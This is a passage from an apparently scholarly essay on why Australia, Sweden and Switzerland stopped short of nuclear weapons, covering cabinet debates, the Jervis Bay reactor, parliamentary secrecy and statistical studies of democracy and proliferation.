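The 1961 exchange was more serious than Broinowski suggests by calling it a sarcastic retort. On 13 June the cabinet decided to support a nuclear test ban only if Britain recognised an obligation to provide Australia with a nuclear capability if it ever needed one. Menzies then wrote to Macmillan asking for either manufacturing data or ready-made weapons.

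Hymans (2000), in *Isotopes and Identity*, offers a likely reason for the change. A week before the cabinet decision, the Australian chiefs of staff had reported that China might explode a nuclear device by the end of the year. Even then, Menzies had in mind that Britain would transfer weapons to Australia in a major war, which was closer to a firmer guarantee than to an Australian arsenal. He dropped the request in September, after the Soviet Union resumed testing and a test ban looked unlikely. By 1963 the chiefs thought a Chinese bomb less imminent, and Australia signed the partial test ban without asking for anything in return.

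### China, Suez and Vietnam

China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. Over the next few years Britain decided to withdraw its forces from "east of Suez", including those in Malaysia and Singapore that had helped protect Australia. The United States also seemed to be growing less committed to Asia. In March 1968 President Johnson scaled back the bombing of North Vietnam and announced that he would not stand for re-election. Australia had sent troops to Vietnam partly to keep the Americans in the region.

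These events made Australian ministers more anxious, but they usually responded by strengthening the alliance. Australia fought in Vietnam and agreed to host American bases for submarine communications and satellite surveillance. The bases probably made Australia a target in a nuclear war, and the government accepted that risk to keep the United States interested in Australia's survival.

Ministers also hedged on nuclear weapons. In 1965 they ordered a study of the nuclear option, with an estimate of what a weapons programme would cost. In 1966, under Menzies's successor, Harold Holt, they rejected a proposed power reactor that could have helped such a programme. But when the United States asked Australia that year to accept international inspection of its research reactors, some ministers preferred to close the main one. They agreed only after defence officials assured them that inspections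 would not directly affect a weapons programme.

*Proliferation Down Under* (Broderick 2014) summarises the secret studies that followed in 1967 and 1968. Officials thought Australia could build 30 weapons in seven to ten years for about 117 million Australian dollars. Hymans puts the figure at 144 million, including extra research, for a programme that could make plutonium for 30 weapons every year. Either way, officials considered a bomb affordable, but defence planners saw no need for one against China as long as Australia could rely on the United States. They expected any Indonesian aggression to take forms, such as subversion, that a bomb would not deter.

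The planners' advice is good evidence that the alliance encouraged restraint, but that advice depended on trusting the Americans. The prime minister who took office in January 1968 didn't trust them.

### The fight inside the government

John Gorton became prime minister unexpectedly, after Holt disappeared while swimming in December 1967 and neither of the leading candidates to replace him could win enough votes in the governing coalition. As a senator in 1957, Gorton had argued that Australia should have some atomic defence of its own instead of relying entirely on British and American weapons.

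Within weeks his government had to decide whether to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Military planners had recommended in February 1968 that Australia be prepared to sign. The Defence Committee, a group of senior officials and service chiefs, discussed the treaty on 21 March. James Plimsoll, the head of the Department of External Affairs, argued for signing because the treaty would restrain other countries, especially Indonesia, and preserve good relations with Washington.

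Philip Baxter, the chairman of the Australian Atomic Energy Commission, opposed him. So did Gorton's chief adviser, Lenox Hewitt, who objected to letting foreign inspectors into the country. Both men thought Australia could build a credible deterrent. Henry Bland, the senior official at Defence, went against his own planners' advice and said Australia could not follow the Americans on everything.

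The American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, met Gorton in Canberra that April. In a cable reprinted in the Nautilus Institute's *Australia nuclear proliferation history*, Rusk reported that Gorton said Australia could not rely on American nuclear weapons, and that in saying so he sounded almost like Charles de Gaulle, the French president who had built his country's nuclear force. American officials who followed Rusk to Canberra found that the atomic energy commission wanted to be able to make a bomb at very short notice.

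Hewitt advised Gorton that peaceful nuclear development could cut the time needed to produce a weapon to about three years. The Australian and American governments considered using American nuclear explosives to blast a harbour at Cape Keraudren, in Western Australia. Broderick argues that Baxter's commission secretly welcomed such projects as a way to get thermonuclear devices onto Australian soil. Hymans sees Gorton's interest in the harbour more as another attempt to tie the United States to Australia's defence. The Americans abandoned the plan as uneconomic and technically unsound.

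By mid-1969 most of the cabinet opposed the treaty, including Gorton and the ministers for defence, supply and national development. External Affairs and the Treasury supported it. In October Gorton opened his election campaign by promising not to sign without major changes. His coalition stayed in office, and he signed the treaty four months later.

President Nixon did not press Australia hard, though American pressure is the obvious explanation and Gorton had expected it. Gorton had told the British high commissioner in 1968 that London and Washington would "twist his arm off". William McMahon, who became external affairs minister in November 1969 and supported the treaty, privately asked the Americans to intervene with his prime minister, but Nixon declined.

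Other countries' decisions probably mattered more. West Germany signed in November 1969 and Japan a week before Gorton's announcement, which made Australia look isolated. Baxter later said that fear of isolation had done most to persuade the officials who recommended signing. Signing before the treaty came into force in March 1970 also committed Australia to little, because the treaty would not then bind it until it ratified. Gorton stressed this in public. In 1968 he had told the high commissioner that it was stupid to sign a treaty without meaning to ratify it, but he now appeared to be doing so.

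### The reactor at Jervis Bay

In the same campaign speech, Gorton promised Australia's first nuclear power station, a 500-megawatt reactor at Jervis Bay, south of Sydney. He presented it as a step into the atomic age and a source of electricity. The minister for national development, David Fairbairn, told the cabinet that the reactor would also produce six tons of plutonium over 25 years, for use in other reactors or for "special purposes". That is roughly 240 kilograms a year, though not all of it would have suited weapons. Gorton admitted in 1999 that the possibility of making a bomb later had been part of the reactor's appeal.

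Seven companies from Britain, the United States, Canada and West Germany submitted bids. Baxter favoured a Canadian heavy-water reactor, which would have been the most useful for a weapons programme. But the government had asked for bids on technical and economic grounds, so he could not use that usefulness, his best argument, to support it. Maurice Timbs, a senior member of Baxter's commission, complained in November 1970 that the Canadian reactor was shortlisted only because it used natural uranium. The commission's scientists chose a British design instead, and Baxter gave way. One of those scientists, Keith Alder, told Hymans that nobody in their right mind would try to make plutonium in the British reactor.

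As in Sweden, engineers on the civil project had made a choice that undermined its military purpose. Secrecy also directly harmed the Australian project. Gorton and Baxter belonged to a minority that supported the bomb, so they had to defend the reactor as a source of electricity, and anyone who checked the price could challenge that argument.

McMahon had done so. When he was treasurer, officials had persuaded him that power from Jervis Bay would cost twice as much as power from Australian coal. On 10 March 1971 he replaced Gorton as leader of the Liberal Party after an internal revolt. In August he ordered a full review of the project's cost, which showed that construction would be much more expensive than expected. The government shelved the reactor after spending 1.25 million dollars on roads, services and housing at the site.

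Gorton's own party removed him as prime minister 21 months before the 1972 election, and another prime minister from the same party stopped the reactor. Some popular accounts wrongly keep Gorton in office until 1972, which makes it look as if the election ended the project. Neither Walsh nor Hymans gives nuclear policy as the reason for Gorton's fall, but his removal left the bomb without its most powerful supporter.

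### McMahon and Whitlam

McMahon left the option open. He supported the treaty but did not ratify it. In 1971 the Department of Defence saw no present need for nuclear weapons but recommended shortening the time needed to get them. Australian technicians also visited the French enrichment plant at Pierrelatte three times between July 1971 and February 1972, because the two countries were considering a joint plant in Australia. The government wanted to earn money from its uranium, but Baxter's handwritten notes show that he was also working out how many bombs such a plant could supply.

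Labor won the December 1972 election under Gough Whitlam, its first victory since the 1940s. The party had supported ratifying the treaty for years. In 1971 its foreign affairs spokesman, William Morrison, had told an American diplomat that the push for a nuclear weapons capability was "irresponsible". Whitlam's government ratified the treaty in January 1973, cancelled Jervis Bay for good and removed Baxter from its technical advisory committees. However, it continued enrichment research and announced in 1974 that it would work with Japan on enrichment.

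The election therefore made a difference to Australia's ratification of the treaty. McMahon might eventually have ratified it, but he had not done so in 21 months, and some of his colleagues still opposed it. The party that won the election already had a settled policy of ratifying the treaty, and did so within weeks of taking office.

### What parliament, press and public did

There is little evidence that public pressure stopped the Australian bomb before 1972. In their histories, Walsh and Hymans describe no Australian equivalent of the Swedish women's federation or the Swiss campaign for a ban, and no case of parliament blocking a nuclear project. Most of the important arguments took place in secret. Hymans considers the effect of electoral politics "at most indirect".

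Some of the most vocal participants in Australia's public debate wanted nuclear weapons. At a crowded seminar at the Australian National University in September 1964, the political scientist A. L. Burns proposed that Britain or the United States give Australia nuclear weapons under its own control. That November, the *Australian Financial Review* speculated that Indonesia would probably get the bomb. The leader of the Democratic Labor Party, a small anti-communist party that had split from Labor, replied that Australia needed its own deterrent. *The Canberra Times* preferred stationing British or American nuclear forces in the country. The Democratic Labor Party kept arguing its case in public, but *The Re-emergence of an Australian Nuclear Weapons Option* (2025) finds that this had no great effect on policy.

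By 1969 newspapers were asking whether Gorton planned to build a bomb, and some urged him to sign the treaty. Whitlam mocked him for signing so grudgingly. This criticism may have strengthened the treaty's supporters in cabinet, though this is hard to show. A 1981 poll found that more than a third of Australians favoured having nuclear bombs, and support had been similar about a decade earlier. Most voters therefore probably opposed the bomb, but the electorate still returned Gorton in 1969 after he publicly rejected the treaty.

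The 1972 election was about issues other than nuclear weapons. The economy was getting worse, the coalition looked exhausted after 23 years in power, and opposition to the Vietnam War was growing. Public anger about nuclear weapons had its clearest effect in 1973, after Australia had already ratified the treaty. Labour unions boycotted French goods over France's tests in the Pacific and pushed Whitlam into a major diplomatic dispute.

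### Institutions, leaders and the alliance

Walsh explains Australian policy mainly by competition within the government. The air force, the supply department and the atomic energy commission kept proposing nuclear weapons, while External Affairs and the Treasury resisted. Outside events gave each side a chance to press its case. He does not think the level of danger can explain the outcome, because officials tried hardest to buy weapons from 1956 to 1961, when Australia was safest, and the country ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty after its security had worsened.

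Hymans puts more weight on how leaders saw their country. In his theory, a leader is likely to want the bomb if he both fears a hostile rival intensely and believes his nation can stand up to it. Fear without that confidence leads him to seek a stronger protector, while confidence without fear gives him little reason to want nuclear weapons. Applied to Australia, the theory looks like this:

| Prime minister | Intense fear of communist Asia | Confidence in Australia's own strength | Nuclear policy |
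|---|---|---|---|
| Menzies, Holt, McMahon | Yes | No | Relied on allies |
| Gorton | Yes | Yes | Prepared an Australian option |
| Whitlam | No | Yes | Renounced the bomb |

Hymans explains Gorton better than Walsh does. The same departments lobbied for the bomb under Menzies and Holt and got very little, so lobbying alone cannot account for the change in 1968. The atomic energy commission was also divided, as Timbs's complaint shows. Inferring a leader's identity from the policies it is meant to explain risks circular reasoning, but Hymans has other evidence. For example, less than a month after taking office, Gorton told the press, without first asking his cabinet, that Australia would send no more troops to Vietnam.

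The theory is less necessary for explaining McMahon, a former treasurer who had reason to object to nuclear power on cost alone, since it was twice the price of power from coal. The departments Walsh emphasizes matter more here. The Treasury supplied the argument that stopped the reactor, and External Affairs kept making the case for the treaty until more receptive governments came to power. A combination of the two explanations fits best. Officials kept both options available, and the choice between them depended heavily on who was prime minister.

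The alliance is a weaker explanation for the final decision. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) argues that allies judge a guarantee largely by the troops their protector keeps nearby. If the protector suddenly withdraws them, allies begin to think about a bomb, and the protector then struggles to change their minds. This fits Australia's anxiety in the late 1960s, although British as well as American troops were leaving and Australia had begun trying to buy weapons ten years earlier. But it fits the final decision poorly. In 1969 Nixon told America's allies in Asia to take on more of their own defence, which should have made an Australian bomb more attractive, yet Australia gave up its plans within four years.

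The strategic scholar Christine Leah disputes the common, long-held assumption that specific American assurances persuaded Australia to ratify the treaty. The known history supports her. Chatham House notes that Australia, unlike Japan, has never had an explicit public promise of American nuclear protection. The government that ratified the treaty condemned Nixon's bombing of North Vietnam soon after taking office, so it is unlikely to have ratified to please him. Its party had already promised to ratify while in opposition.

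The Wilson Center's *Australia and the Bomb* summarises Leah's book as arguing that Australia stopped seeking nuclear weapons once the region became more stable. T. V. Paul similarly attributes Australian restraint to a lack of serious threats. Hymans (2009), in *Australia's search for security*, rejects Paul's explanation as too simple for a country that had spent years worrying about Asia. How serious the danger seemed depended a great deal on who was assessing it. Whitlam recognised communist China, and in 1973 his defence minister said that Australia faced no foreseeable threat for fifteen years. Gorton and McMahon had resisted such optimism even as official threat assessments began to change. The Liberals nevertheless kept Whitlam's policy when they returned to power in 1975, even though India had tested a nuclear device the year before. By then both main parties had lost much of their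 old fear of China.

The alliance probably made Menzies and Holt less interested in an Australian bomb. But it was in place when Scherger asked for weapons, when Gorton resisted the treaty and when Whitlam ratified it, so it can't explain why they wanted different things.

### Whether the decision will last

Australian officials continued to discuss nuclear weapons after ratification. In 1976 the Department of Defence saw no need for them but advised the government to review the country's potential to develop them, so that Australia would not fall behind others in the region. The foreign minister, Bill Hayden, raised the subject again in the mid-1980s. Broderick writes that he recommended an independent deterrent, while Walsh says only that he brought the matter up. Australia did not pursue the idea, and in 1985 it committed itself further by signing a treaty for a nuclear-free zone in the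 South Pacific.

Leah and Lyon (2010), in *Three visions of the bomb*, doubt Hymans's suggestion that Australians moved from one settled view of nuclear weapons to another. They find three views competing over several decades: that a few responsible great powers should hold the weapons, that Australia should have its own, and that nobody should. The treaty marginalised the second view, which was Gorton's. They think that view could return if more countries acquired nuclear weapons or if American protection became less certain.

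Leah and Crispin Rovere later argued for an Australian bomb, on the grounds that American protection might fail in a war with China. The Strategist's *Australia and nuclear weapons* criticises their further claim that Australia could count as a legitimate nuclear-armed state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and notes that Leah accepted earlier criticism of their article. Another reply, The National Interest's *6 Reasons Why Australia Won't Get Nuclear Weapons*, argues that decades of Australian policy will be hard to reverse.

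An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, identifies four conditions behind Australia's earlier push for nuclear weapons: a sense of danger, the necessary industry, a committed leader and support within the bureaucracy. It found only one of them present at the time of publication. But it warned that a worsening outlook and a change of leader could undo an established policy, much as they nearly did in 1968.

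More recent disputes have often been about American weapons. In February 2023 a Greens senator questioned the foreign minister and the head of the defence department about them at a parliamentary hearing, according to Declassified Australia's *AUSTRALIA’S SECRET EMBRACE OF U.S. NUCLEAR PLANNING* (2026). The outlet, which is critical of the alliance, complains that Australians may not know whether American bombers visiting Darwin are carrying nuclear bombs.

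## How much parliaments and voters knew

Parties, parliaments and voters could have stopped the nuclear weapons plans only if they knew about them. In all three countries, a small group of officials and ministers knew much more than parliament did, but what they hid and how well they hid it varied by country.

### The Swedish limit and the work done under it

Swedish secrecy began with the first request for money, and parliament probably funded the first Swedish work on the bomb without knowing it. On 17 August 1945, the day a military representative asked FOA about the atomic bomb, the commander-in-chief applied to the government for research funds. Jonter found that the application did not mention nuclear weapons and asked that the money not be tied to any particular subject. Parliament approved 1.625 million kronor.

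By 1958 the question of whether Sweden should build nuclear weapons was public knowledge, and parliament had limited FOA, the defence research institute, to protection research. In May 1960 the government gave FOA a more detailed directive, which allowed it to study the effects of nuclear weapons, their use in combat and protection against them, but not to do research aimed at "basic technical and economic information for the manufacture and testing of nuclear weapons".

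| Period | Official limit | Work by FOA and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| July 1958 to mid-1960 | No research aimed directly at weapon design | FOA asks AB Atomenergi how Sweden could make weapons-grade plutonium, and at what cost |
| Budget years 1960/61 and 1961/62 | No research aimed at information for making or testing weapons | AB Atomenergi supplies plans for a plutonium factory, with costs and staffing; FOA helps with the 1962 military study of 100 weapons |
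| From 1962/63 | The government issues no further directive | FOA makes plutonium metal; AB Atomenergi completes another reactor study in 1964 |

Some of the work was very specific. FOA gave the aircraft maker Saab the outside dimensions of a 50-kiloton device so that it could design a ground-launched missile. When the head of the army asked how small a nuclear shell could be, FOA answered that a 15-centimetre calibre gun could fire one weighing 40 kilograms. In his follow-up study of AB Atomenergi, Jonter counts eight investigations into the best reactor for producing weapons-grade plutonium, six of them from 1960 or later.

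FOA could reasonably defend part of this, because researchers need to know how a weapon works to protect people against it. Jonter accepts that this covers a good deal of design work. But knowing the cost of a Swedish plutonium factory does not help protect a tank from an enemy bomb. He considers two other possible excuses. One is that the commander-in-chief, who wanted many of the studies, was not bound by the directive. The other is that the directive prohibited research aimed at producing such information but allowed FOA to supply the information itself. Jonter calls the second reading charitable, and asks what purpose the limit served if FOA could get round it with a different client or a clever choice of words.

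The government stopped issuing the directive after two years. Jonter thinks ministers wanted the research to go further but did not dare ask parliament, which would very likely have refused. He infers this from the political situation, since the government's reasons are unknown.

### The articles of 1985 and the inquiry

Most Swedes learned about this work from Christer Larsson, whose series in the magazine *Ny Teknik* began in 1985. Larsson alleged that a small circle of ministers, officers and researchers had deceived the public, parliament and part of the government. In his account, they went against parliament's instructions and used secret funds to push through plutonium production, design research and the manufacture of bomb components.

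According to the political scientist Stefan Lindström, the story came out so late partly because Swedish researchers had a kind of "archive-blindness". Sweden had become known for its work on disarmament, and it seemed tactless to remind people that leading Social Democrats had once wanted the bomb.

The government responded by appointing Olof Forssberg, the defence ministry lawyer, to investigate, with full access to FOA's archive. In 1987 he rejected almost everything Larsson had written. He concluded that FOA had always followed the government's rules, that ministers knew what it was doing, and that they had kept parliament informed. In his view, parliament had banned only research aimed directly at designing a bomb, and had accepted that protection research would produce some knowledge useful for one. But he also found that until 1968 an important secondary motive for the research was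 to keep open the option of making Swedish nuclear weapons. The material behind his report stayed secret until May 1995, so outsiders could not check much of it for eight years.

Jonter's view falls between Forssberg's and Larsson's. He agrees with Forssberg that parliament never banned every preparation for a bomb, and he thinks Larsson went too far in saying that parliament was misled. Parliament's standing committee on defence had the right to see the secret papers. Most members of parliament never looked into the matter and lived, as Jonter puts it, in "blissful ignorance". He also thinks it obvious that the government, and certainly the defence minister, Sven Andersson, knew about the studies. But he rejects Forssberg's claim that FOA never exceeded the limits on its research, and finds that it did so on a few occasions between 1958 and 1962. Anders Fröman, a former FOA researcher who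 helped Jonter get the documents declassified, disagreed with his report's analysis of the protection research.

Jonter is persuasive on the breaches, but he may be too generous about parliament. Members could consult secret papers, but this right was of limited use if they didn't know which papers existed, and those who read them presumably couldn't quote them in open debate. If ministers let the directive lapse because they expected parliament to refuse anything wider, they were avoiding its control, even if they told it nothing false. But the Social Democratic committee had admitted in a published report that nobody could draw an exact line between protection and design, so a careful reader could have guessed that the researchers would sometimes cross it.

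### Swiss secrets and Swiss questions

Swiss officials were less careful about the truth. In 1946 the government asked parliament to support research on atomic energy. The defence minister, Karl Kobelt, stressed its military side but assured members that no nuclear armament was planned. Stussi-Lauterburg calls this a rather liberal interpretation of the study commission's secret instructions, which covered weapons. He adds that Kobelt could hardly have said anything else, because admitting to an interest in the bomb would have brought irresistible pressure from abroad. The assurance was narrowly accurate, since Switzerland had no plan in 1946 to acquire nuclear weapons, but it misled parliament about what the commission was for.

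The second commission, which first met on 29 March 1957, was more secretive. The chief of the general staff, Louis de Montmollin, declared its business secret and forbade members to discuss it with anyone he had not approved. Eight other people knew about it at first, among them the foreign ministry's chief lawyer, the government's delegate for atomic energy and the director of a reactor company. Parliament had no representative on the commission. The declaration of July 1958 made the government's general intention public, and after that only how far the preparations had gone remained secret.

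That secrecy was incomplete. Alfred Schaller, a member of parliament, described the Swiss uranium reserve at Wimmis in a magazine in September 1958, but official papers about it remained classified. In August 1981 the Federal Council decided to lift the secrecy and put the uranium under international inspection, apparently unaware that Schaller had already disclosed the reserve.

The report of 15 November 1963 on making a Swiss bomb was 58 pages long and unsigned. American officials had apparently heard about it while the planners were still writing it, and were somewhat alarmed. A month after the report was finished, Willi Bretscher, speaking for a committee of the lower house, said that Switzerland could keep studying whether to acquire nuclear weapons after signing the test ban. Members therefore knew the option was still open, but three ministers had recently heard much more, including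 what an arsenal might cost.

Paul Schmid, one of the programme's own experts, then objected to the secrecy. He had drawn up an 11-page proposal for the preparatory work in March 1964. On 14 May the chief of the general staff, Jakob Annasohn, told the defence minister that Schmid found it against his character to lie constantly rather than say what the studies were about. Annasohn agreed, and neither man saw a need to hide the studies, since they did not commit Switzerland to anything. Their objection had no effect.

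This is the strongest evidence that Swiss officials did more than keep quiet, because it comes from two men who wanted the work to go ahead and had no reason to discredit it. It also suggests the two men thought the programme could continue if it became public. They may have been wrong, since parliament had just been asked to pay more for the Mirage.

On 9 December 1964, three months after the Mirage inquiry reported, Helmut Hubacher formally asked in the lower house whether any body in the defence ministry was dealing with nuclear armament, or with making or testing nuclear weapons in Switzerland, and who its members were. It is unclear whether he was guessing about testing, but in April the army's chief planner had signed a five-page paper on underground explosions in a part of Switzerland where the army could seal off everything within two or three kilometres. Stussi-Lauterburg takes the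 question as proof that secrecy had become impossible. However, the Federal Council had cut the programme back to one expert six months earlier, so Hubacher was asking about work that ministers had already refused to fund properly.

The working committee set up in 1969 attracted less attention at home. In 1985 the West German military attaché asked for copies of some of its studies, whose authors and titles he already knew. The committee's technical secretary was not surprised, and sought permission to give the attaché part of what he wanted in exchange for something else. Whether the attaché ever got the studies is unclear. The Federal Council had forbidden foreign contacts on nuclear weapons without its approval, but Stussi-Lauterburg thinks officials had forgotten this rule too.

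In 1987 Paul Rechsteiner asked the government two questions within a week. The government answered plainly that the committee still existed and that it had not decided whether to extend the committee's work beyond 1988. By then the chief of the general staff had signalled that he supported closing the committee. The questions may have sped up the closure, but they didn't cause it.

### What Australians heard about the reactor

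Australian governments were fairly open about wanting to keep the option of acquiring nuclear weapons. On 19 September 1957 Robert Menzies told parliament that three nuclear powers were enough and that Australia did not want the weapons for the present. The next day, according to Reynolds and Lee, he made clear that Australia might want them later. He did not mention Frederick Scherger's approach to the British the month before, and may not have known about it.

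Ministers were much less open about reactors. In June 1965 David Fairbairn, the minister for national development, proposed to cabinet a 250-megawatt heavy-water reactor costing 32 million pounds. Broinowski quotes him as saying it would produce "considerable quantities of plutonium". That November the Australian Atomic Energy Commission told diplomats that a power reactor would save at least five years if the government later decided to develop nuclear weapons. The commission also began a secret enrichment project, code-named Whistle, in 1965, but did not tell the Department of External Affairs until April 1967. For part of that time, diplomats were working on the Non-Proliferation Treaty without knowing about the project.

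In public, Prime Minister Gorton presented the Jervis Bay reactor as a civilian power project. Early in 1969 he said in *Nuclear Power in Australia* (Gorton, 1969) that nuclear power would soon be able to compete with other sources of electricity in some areas. On 12 June, in *Nuclear Power* (Gorton, 1969), he announced a feasibility study for the station. He described the station as a pilot project from which the states could learn, with surplus power for sale to New South Wales. He mentioned waste, licensing, accident liability and international safeguards, but not weapons. In October he promised that construction would begin within three years (*Gorton Confirms Naval Base Project*, The Press, 1969).

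In cabinet, ministers argued about the reactor's military purpose. According to Wright (2000) and Brendan Nicholson's report in *The Age* on the newly released cabinet papers of 1969, Fairbairn argued that the reactor had long-term defence implications. The treasurer, William McMahon, replied that nuclear weapons would cost far more than the power station and that ministers should consider them separately. He also warned that the government could lose about 100 million dollars on a project priced at 131.3 million.

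This exchange makes one of Broinowski's claims look too strong. He writes that Philip Baxter and the physicist Ernest Titterton exploited ministers' ignorance of nuclear technology and promoted reactors for electricity without admitting the link to plutonium. Ministers may well have been unable to compare reactor designs, but Fairbairn had told them about the plutonium in 1965, and by 1969 the treasurer knew enough to object to the defence argument.

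Australian voters in 1969 had some reason to suspect that the planned reactor was connected to a bomb. W. C. Wentworth, a Liberal member of parliament and former chairman of the atomic energy commission, had called for an Australian bomb and for a reactor in the Snowy Mountains to make plutonium. From March 1968 newspapers and academics argued openly about the treaty. Ian Bellany of the Australian National University published a paper on an Australian nuclear force, in which he concluded that the country could not afford the missiles to deliver it. Gorton promised a reactor and opposed the treaty in the same election campaign, and some newspapers suspected a connection. But the government did not confirm it, so people voted without knowing one of the main reasons for the reactor. Gorton admitted his interest in a bomb only in 1999, and the 1969 cabinet papers became public on 1 January 2000.

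### Control without full knowledge

Secrecy arguably left voters and parliaments with little real control. Sterre van Buuren, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, argues in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that citizens can govern through representatives only if they know enough to judge the alternatives and can remove the people in charge. By that standard, Swiss voters in 1962 and Australian voters in 1969 did not know enough. Most Swedish members of parliament could not have said what FOA was doing either, although nuclear weapons work took up 26.5% of its research in 1965/66, by the defence staff's figures.

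But van Buuren also treats parliament's regular approval of defence budgets as a form of consent to keeping nuclear weapons, though not to using them. By the same reasoning, a parliament can prevent an arsenal by not funding it, even if its members have never read a secret report. The secret work in all three countries was mostly studies and laboratory research, which were cheap. Making bombs required reactors, reprocessing or enrichment plants, and years of heavy spending that was hard to hide, especially in Switzerland, where even the studies needed their own budget line.

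No parliament ever voted down a request to build the bomb, which complicates this second conclusion. Swedish ministers refused the money in 1960 and 1966, and Swiss ministers did so in 1964. Parliaments influenced these decisions because ministers anticipated how they would react. That expectation was strongest in Sweden, where a long public debate had shown ministers how divided their own party was. Jonter explains the lapsed directive by ministers' fear of parliament, which led them to stop defining the limits of the research but also kept them from asking for a weapons programme.

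Control over spending gave parliaments much less power over projects with both civilian and military uses. A vote for Jervis Bay would have been a vote for a power station, and members could have approved it without knowing that it might supply plutonium for bombs. The same was true of the Swedish heavy-water programme, which parliament supported as an energy project. The Australian reactor was abandoned for economic reasons, not because parliament stopped it. If coal had been expensive in Australia, Gorton might have obtained a source of plutonium without asking parliament about a weapon.

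No government could have carried out a decision to build a bomb for long without money from parliament. Parliaments had less control over hedging, which meant preparing to build a weapon without deciding to do so. Officials in all three countries could reduce the time needed to build one while parliament and voters knew little about it, and the main limit on them was the caution of their own ministers.

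## Whether democracies give up nuclear weapons programmes more often

Sweden, Switzerland and Australia stopped short of building nuclear weapons, but other democracies built them: the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel. Crediting democracy with the first three countries' restraint requires comparing both groups with dictatorships.

In the simplest comparison, democracies that took an interest in nuclear weapons were more likely to get them than other countries were. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) sorts countries by whether they had explored the nuclear option, pursued a weapon or acquired one. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012) reprints an updated version of the list, with 25 countries that had at least explored nuclear weapons by 2009. Eight of these were democracies for all or nearly all of the time they were interested. Five of the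 eight got the bomb, and Sweden, Switzerland and Australia did not. Of the other 17 countries, only five got it: the Soviet Union, China, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan's programme began under an elected government, so counting it as a democracy would widen the gap.

A different list gives the opposite answer. In February 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. Carl Robichaud's essay in Asterisk lists them as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany (meaning West Germany) and Israel. Two of the six democracies, India and Israel, built a bomb, as did both of the other countries, China and South Africa. The list has the advantage of predating the outcome, but it covers very few countries and leaves out those that already had the weapon.

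### Starting a programme

Statistical studies try to do better by including nearly every country and allowing for other differences between them. Singh and Way used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country takes a step towards the bomb in a given year if it hasn't already taken it. They found that these steps were strongly linked to economic development, outside threats, the lack of a security guarantee from a great power and weak ties to the world economy. Neither being democratic nor becoming more democratic made a clear difference to whether a country explored or pursued the bomb.

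Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, divided nuclear proliferation into having a weapons programme and possessing weapons. In the 2007 article that the codebook accompanies, they found that democracy had a negligible effect on both.

An average effect near zero could come from two real effects that cancel out. Open government makes it harder for officers and scientists to build up a programme in secret, as the Swedish military found. But the bomb has been popular in France, India and Pakistan, and an elected politician can win votes by backing it. A statistical study by Matthew Kroenig even found that democracies were more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

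Way and Weeks argue that earlier researchers made the wrong comparison by treating all dictatorships alike. They focus on personalist dictatorships, in which one leader dominates the security forces, appointments and any ruling party. Such a leader often keeps his army weak for fear of a coup, and a nuclear programme gives him military strength that scientists control instead of generals. He also faces few veto points, stages at which a body or group can stop a policy.

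To test this, they scored most regimes from 1946 to 2009 on eight questions about the leader's personal power. They ran each test with both Singh and Way's dates and Jo and Gartzke's. Their main models leave out alliances and past conflicts because a personalist ruler may himself cause them. The models use the number of a country's neighbours as a rough measure of danger.

| Result from Way and Weeks | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
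|---|---|---|
| Share of years spent pursuing the bomb, personalist regimes | 7% | 5.4% |
| Share of years spent pursuing the bomb, all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds of pursuing it in a given year, personalist regimes against all others | 5.0 times | 6.1 times |
| Yearly risk of starting a programme, personalist regimes against all others | 3.0 times | 3.2 times |
| Odds of pursuing it, other dictatorships against democracies | 1.5 times (not significant) | 1.9 times (not significant) |

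The third and fourth rows come from models that exclude countries whose economies are too small to build a bomb. When Way and Weeks also count exploration, which adds Switzerland, the odds ratio in the same kind of model falls to about 3.4.

The first three rows partly reflect how long programmes last. Libya, for example, pursued a bomb from 1970 to 2003 without getting one. The fourth row avoids this problem by counting only the starts of programmes, but there are just 15 or 17 of them. In four of the eight versions of that test, the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Personalist rulers are probably more likely to seek the bomb, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

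The last row matters most for comparing democracies with dictatorships in general. Other dictatorships had somewhat higher odds than democracies, but the estimate is very imprecise. With Singh and Way's dates, their true odds could plausibly be anywhere from half to nearly five times those of democracies. This doesn't show that the two behave alike, but it leaves open the possibility that colleagues who can refuse a leader are what restrain him, and a party committee or a military junta can include such colleagues too.

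Leaders' backgrounds also seem to matter. In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) studied 1,322 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000 and found that former rebels were 542% more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons. They argue that people who have fought a government value independence, distrust allies' promises and accept more risk. Their data count Charles de Gaulle as a rebel, but leaving him out hardly changes the result. The theory doesn't explain John Gorton, the Australian leader who most wanted a bomb, because he shared de Gaulle's distrust of American protection but had never been a rebel.

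### Giving one up

Most of this research concerns why countries start nuclear weapons programmes, and the reasons for stopping may be different. In *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, Mattiacci and Jones (2016) used a model in which countries can move away from the bomb as well as towards it. They found that countries with nuclear latency, meaning the industry needed to build a weapon, were more likely to pursue and acquire one, but also more likely to give up a programme. They argue that such a country loses little by stopping because it could start again later.

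This fits Switzerland, which set up its committee on threshold status in the year it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Sweden, whose ministers in 1968 left themselves room to reconsider. On this account, hedging made it easier for Sweden to do without a weapon, even though it also brought the country closer to having one.

Mattiacci and Jones also found that the non-proliferation regime, the treaty and the rules around it, discouraged countries without programmes from starting but made those with programmes less likely to stop. The second effect seems not to fit Sweden, Switzerland and Australia, which all renounced the bomb by joining the treaty. One possible reason for the finding is that the treaty drew in half-hearted governments early and left mainly determined ones outside it or cheating within it. As CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*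 points out, leaders choose whether to join, and some countries that joined had no interest in the weapons to begin with. Sweden had refused to fund weapons preparations two years before the treaty opened for signature, so its reversal was already well under way when it signed.

### Why the numbers can't settle it

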